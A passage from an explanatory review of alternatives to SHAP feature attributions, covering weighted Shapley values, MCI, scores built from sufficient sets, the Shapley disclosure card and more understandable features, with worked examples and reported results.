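| Equal (Shapley) | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

They then tried 13 sets of weights, including the equal weights that SHAP uses, on four regression and four classification datasets. WeightedSHAP could therefore hardly do worse than SHAP on the measure used to select the weights. Its results on accuracy are more informative. On a fraud dataset, its 14 top-ranked features separated fraud from other cases almost perfectly (0.995 on a scale where 1 is perfect), a level the Shapley ranking never reached. In one image of a handwritten 9, WeightedSHAP highlighted the final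 stroke that distinguishes a 9 from a 0, which SHAP missed, though Kwon and Zou picked images on which the two methods differed most.

These comparisons are all calculations and involved no human participants. Changing the weights also does not remove the dependence on the population. In the model that requires both features, the rarer one adds 0.64 if it joins first and 0.8 if it joins last, while the more common one adds 0.04 or 0.2. The rarer feature therefore ranks first under any weights, so swapping the frequencies still reverses the ranking.

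Kwon and Zou acknowledge that researchers have no agreed measure for choosing the weights. *FW-Shapley* (2025), a paper on fast estimation of weighted scores, warns that very skewed weights are unsuitable in practice. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) points out that a feature may help a prediction when few others are known and harm it when most are, so weights concentrated on either case would miss the other effect. The paper proposes another rule from game theory, the least core, which is meant to leave no coalition far short of its own payoff. For the three musicians, this gives the earlier split of 500, 300 and 100.

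### The largest contribution instead of the average

In *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020) designed MCI for scientists who use a model to study something like a disease. MCI scores a feature by its largest contribution instead of its average. A contribution is how much adding the feature to a set of others improves prediction of the outcome across the whole dataset, so MCI does not explain individual predictions.

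They illustrate the problem with an outcome that occurs when feature 1 is present along with feature 2, feature 3 or both. Each feature is present half the time, independently of the others. A coalition's payoff is the information it provides about the outcome, in bits. The table shows the effect of adding three copies of feature 1 to the dataset.

| | Shapley, no copies | Shapley, three copies | MCI, with or without copies |
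|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Each copy of feature 1 | | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Feature 2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Feature 3 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Under the Shapley value, feature 1 falls from first place to last. A scientist who suspected one biological mechanism and measured four proteins related to it would therefore see all four drop down the list. MCI avoids this because it uses a feature's largest contribution to any coalition, and a copy contributes most to a coalition that contains neither the original nor another copy. The Shapley value averages over all orders, so those in which the copy adds nothing lower its score.

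Identical features thus each get full credit, and the scores can add up to more than the total payoff. In this example, they add up to 1.25 bits even without any copies, although the three features together provide only 0.95 bits, so MCI scores cannot be treated as shares of the total. Calculating them exactly takes time that grows exponentially with the number of features. Because each score is a maximum over coalitions, sampling only some of the coalitions can underestimate it but never overestimate it.

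Taking the maximum can also magnify misleading credit. In Harel and colleagues' example, earaches help predict cancer only once the researcher knows who chews gum, and MCI would credit earaches with whatever they add then. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) rejects one of MCI's axioms for a similar reason. It would credit a feature only if the feature and the outcome share a cause or one causes the other.

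MCI depends on the population as much as the Shapley value does. When an outcome requires two independent features, one found in 20% of people and the other in 80%, their MCI scores are 0.58 and 0.14 bits respectively. Swapping the frequencies swaps the scores. There seem to be no published tests of whether people understand MCI scores or make better decisions with them.

### Scores built from sufficient sets

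Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, who had found irrelevant features outranking relevant ones, propose a more radical change in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024). They attribute the problem to the payoffs, which they replace while keeping the Shapley formula. In their game, a coalition has a payoff of 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it is not. They call the resulting Shapley values corrected SHAP scores.

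The lender in the earlier example judges returning customers on their repayment record and new customers on their income. The accepted customer is returning and has a good record and a high income. The record and either of the other two features form a sufficient set. Customer status completes a sufficient set only when it is added second, right after the record, which happens in one of the six possible orders. The same is true of income. The record completes the set in the other four orders, so the scores are 1/6 for status, 2/3 for record and 1/6 for income. For the rejected customer, who has a bad record, status and record are both necessary and income is irrelevant.

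| Customer and score | Status | Record | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, ordinary SHAP | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Accepted, corrected SHAP | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| Rejected, ordinary SHAP | −0.25 | −0.375 | 0.125 |
| Rejected, corrected SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Corrected scores are zero for irrelevant features and positive for relevant ones. They also work when the classes are categories with no meaningful average. But the scores are never negative, so they can't show that a feature counted against the outcome. In the committee that voted two to one in favour, each yes vote would score 1/2 and the no vote 0.

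An all-or-nothing payoff also treats a coalition that almost guarantees the prediction like one that says nothing about it. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, try to recover this information. Their method, AxFi, finds every minimal set of features whose values could change the prediction and counts the altered inputs that do so. Each set's count is then split equally among its members. If there are $m$ such sets, and set $Y$ has $w_Y$ altered inputs, feature $i$ scores

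$$\frac1m\sum_{Y\ni i}\frac{w_Y}{|Y|}$$

In their example, any two of three features are sufficient, so the corrected SHAP scores would be 1/3 each. But the prediction changes under one way of altering features 1 and 2, four ways of altering features 1 and 3, and two ways of altering features 2 and 3. Feature 3 therefore scores $\tfrac13(\tfrac42+\tfrac22)=1$, feature 1 scores 5/6 and feature 2 scores 1/2. Feature 3 scores highest because fixing it rules out the most ways of changing the prediction. A second version uses the Banzhaf index, which averages equally over all coalitions rather than over all orders of joining. It replaces $1/|Y|$ with $1/2^{|Y|-1}$, which makes no difference for sets of one or two features.

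Other rules use only the minimal sufficient sets. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* describes three such rules and a lender that approves anyone who has good credit, has a large bank balance, or is over 20 and borrowing for education. For an applicant who qualifies in all three ways, the Holler-Packel index counts the minimal sufficient sets that contain each feature, so all four features score 1. The responsibility index is one divided by the size of the smallest such set, so credit and balance score 1 each, and age and purpose score 1/2 each. The Deegan-Packel index gives the same scores as the responsibility index here. The corrected SHAP scores would be 5/12 each for credit and balance and 1/12 each for age and purpose. The minimal sufficient sets determine which features should get a nonzero score, but not how large that score should be.

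### Do these scores still depend on the population?

In the model that requires both features, only the pair is sufficient, so each feature gets a corrected score of 1/2 however common it is. AxFi gives the same result. Scores built this way therefore do not depend on how often each value occurs, whereas scores from all the other rules do.

These alternative scores still depend on which inputs count as possible. Suppose a model uses height in centimetres and ignores height in inches. If the analyst allows inputs in which the two measurements disagree, only height in centimetres is sufficient to determine the output, and it scores 1. If the analyst allows only consistent measurements, either one is sufficient and each scores 1/2. This is another form of the choice between marginal and conditional scores. AxFi also counts altered inputs, so recording a feature in finer steps can change the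 scores. Huang and colleagues assume that features are independent and suggest adding constraints to represent dependence.

Checking every possible input is also infeasible for complex models, so the analyst checks only a sample. A set of features then counts as sufficient if no sampled input contradicts it. If everyone in the sample happened to have feature 2, feature 1 would be sufficient for the two-feature model and would get all the credit. The scores again depend on the data, but now on which combinations appear rather than how often.

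### Which models are within reach?

In a 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues report that no known algorithm calculates corrected SHAP scores exactly in polynomial time, meaning time that grows manageably with the size of the problem. Their program, nuSHAP, samples orders in which features join a coalition and checks at each step whether the coalition is sufficient. This check is fast for several families of simple classifiers, but for others nuSHAP relies on sampled inputs.

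They ran nuSHAP on logistic regression, decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers, boosted trees and a neural network for handwritten digits. An explanation took between 1.5 and 4.5 seconds on average for tabular data and 49 seconds for a digit, for which SHAP took 281 seconds. SHAP was faster on several of the smaller datasets.

The two programs often ranked features differently. Their average similarity ranged from 0.84 on a small iris dataset to 0.00 on the digits dataset, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top of the list. Létoffé and colleagues describe this as essentially no correlation, which fits the digits result but not the iris one. Low similarity also doesn't show which ranking is better.

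AxFi is practical mainly for decision trees, for which it runs in polynomial time and took less than 0.01 seconds per case. For other models, the number of sets it needs can grow exponentially. AxFi took about 490 seconds to explain one prediction by boosted trees on a dataset of vehicles, compared with 0.001 seconds for SHAP.

An advantage over SHAP has been easier to demonstrate with models built to deceive. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* tested a classifier that hides its use of race as the one in Taufiq and colleagues' experiment does. SHAP ranked race first for 42% of defendants, while the three rules based on sufficient sets did so for 87–95%, counting ties. None of these papers tested its scores on people. Their case rests on the claim that a relevant feature should never score zero, and nobody has checked whether people make fewer mistakes when they use the new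 scores.

### A card to go with the scores

Pliatsika's disclosure card, called the Shapley card, records the choices behind an explanation in eight fields. Here is one for an invented loan refusal.

| Field | Question | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Intended context | Why does this explanation exist? | To show a refused applicant how they differ from approved ones |
| Explicand | Who is it about? | Applicant 4417 |
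| Model | What produces the outcome? | A linear scorecard with five features |
| Target | Which output does it explain? | The credit score, which is 92 points (approval requires 100) |
| Reference | Compared with whom? | A random 500 of the applicants approved last year, whose average score is 112 |
| Attributes | Which features count as players? | Missed payments, debt, years in job, income and loan purpose (all its categories together) |
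| Assumptions | How are unknown features filled in? | By the marginal rule |
| Other | Are the scores estimates? | Yes, with a sampling error of up to 1 point per feature |

Suppose the attributions are −14 for missed payments, −8 for debt, −4 for years in the job, +6 for income and 0 for loan purpose. They add up to −20, which the applicant can check against the card, since 92 is 20 less than 112. The card also shows where the −4 comes from. Approved applicants have on average 2 more years in their jobs than this applicant, and each year is worth 2 points. With a different reference group, the −4 could become +4, as in the earlier job-tenure example, but the applicant can now see which group the lender chose and ask for another.

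The target field matters as much as the reference. If the lender explained the decision itself, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the scores would add up to −1 against the same approved applicants, and the order of the scores could change. Pliatsika shows that choosing the target well can also help find errors. In the survival-show example, the model rejected some contestants it should have wait-listed. Explaining only whether the model chose "wait-list" pointed to height, and changing height alone then showed that the model had put the cut-off at about 50.3 instead of 50.

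The reference entry should be specific. If the analyst used 100 rows or a set of cluster centres, the entry should say so instead of just "training data", because, as Hwang and colleagues note, that choice changes the distribution that SHAP approximates.

Some researchers think that full causal knowledge would leave only one correct Shapley value and make such a record unnecessary. Pliatsika replies that causal knowledge could settle how to fill in unknown features, but someone would still have to choose the reference group and the output. One reply to the complaint that eight fields are too much for most readers is that hiding the choices does not remove them, though Pliatsika calls for simpler designs for people with less technical knowledge.

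Nobody has reported testing the card on users. Xuan and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would help them, because most people given a short explanatory note still failed to recognise which questions a SHAP chart could not answer. Neither the scores nor the card shows that the invented applicant needs 8 more points, or that four more years in the job would provide them. The card would probably be more useful to an auditor, who could use it to repeat the calculation with another reference group.

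### Features that people understand

A complete card is little help to someone who doesn't know what a feature means. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this before training the model by asking people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets. One dataset was about telephone customers who might switch companies, and the other was about medical signs of smoking. Each feature received about 30 ratings.

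For each dataset, they trained one random forest on the five most informative features and another on the five most understandable of the eight or nine most informative. On the medical data, the second forest used age and weight instead of two blood measurements, GTP and serum creatinine. They then turned the SHAP scores into short texts that named the features supporting the prediction and any that counted against it.

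The two kinds of model were about equally accurate, at roughly 75% on each dataset after adjusting for the unequal sizes of the classes. But limiting the model to five features may reduce accuracy. A random forest with all 24 medical features reached 83% in the researchers' preliminary runs, though with different settings.

Rossberg and colleagues had 59 people rate the texts one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. The texts with understandable features scored 1.03 points higher for the telephone data and 0.08 higher for the medical data, but neither difference was statistically significant. Another 60 people saw two texts about the same case and chose the one they understood better. They chose the text with understandable features an estimated 64.5% of the time for the telephone data and about 71.5% for the medical data, both significantly more often than chance.

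This is the only remedy here that was tested on people. The test measured what they thought they understood, but did not check whether they could answer questions about the model or make better decisions. The method also does not remove the dependence on the population. The texts describe values as above or below average without naming the group being averaged, so even a reader who understands every feature would still need the reference field of Pliatsika's card.
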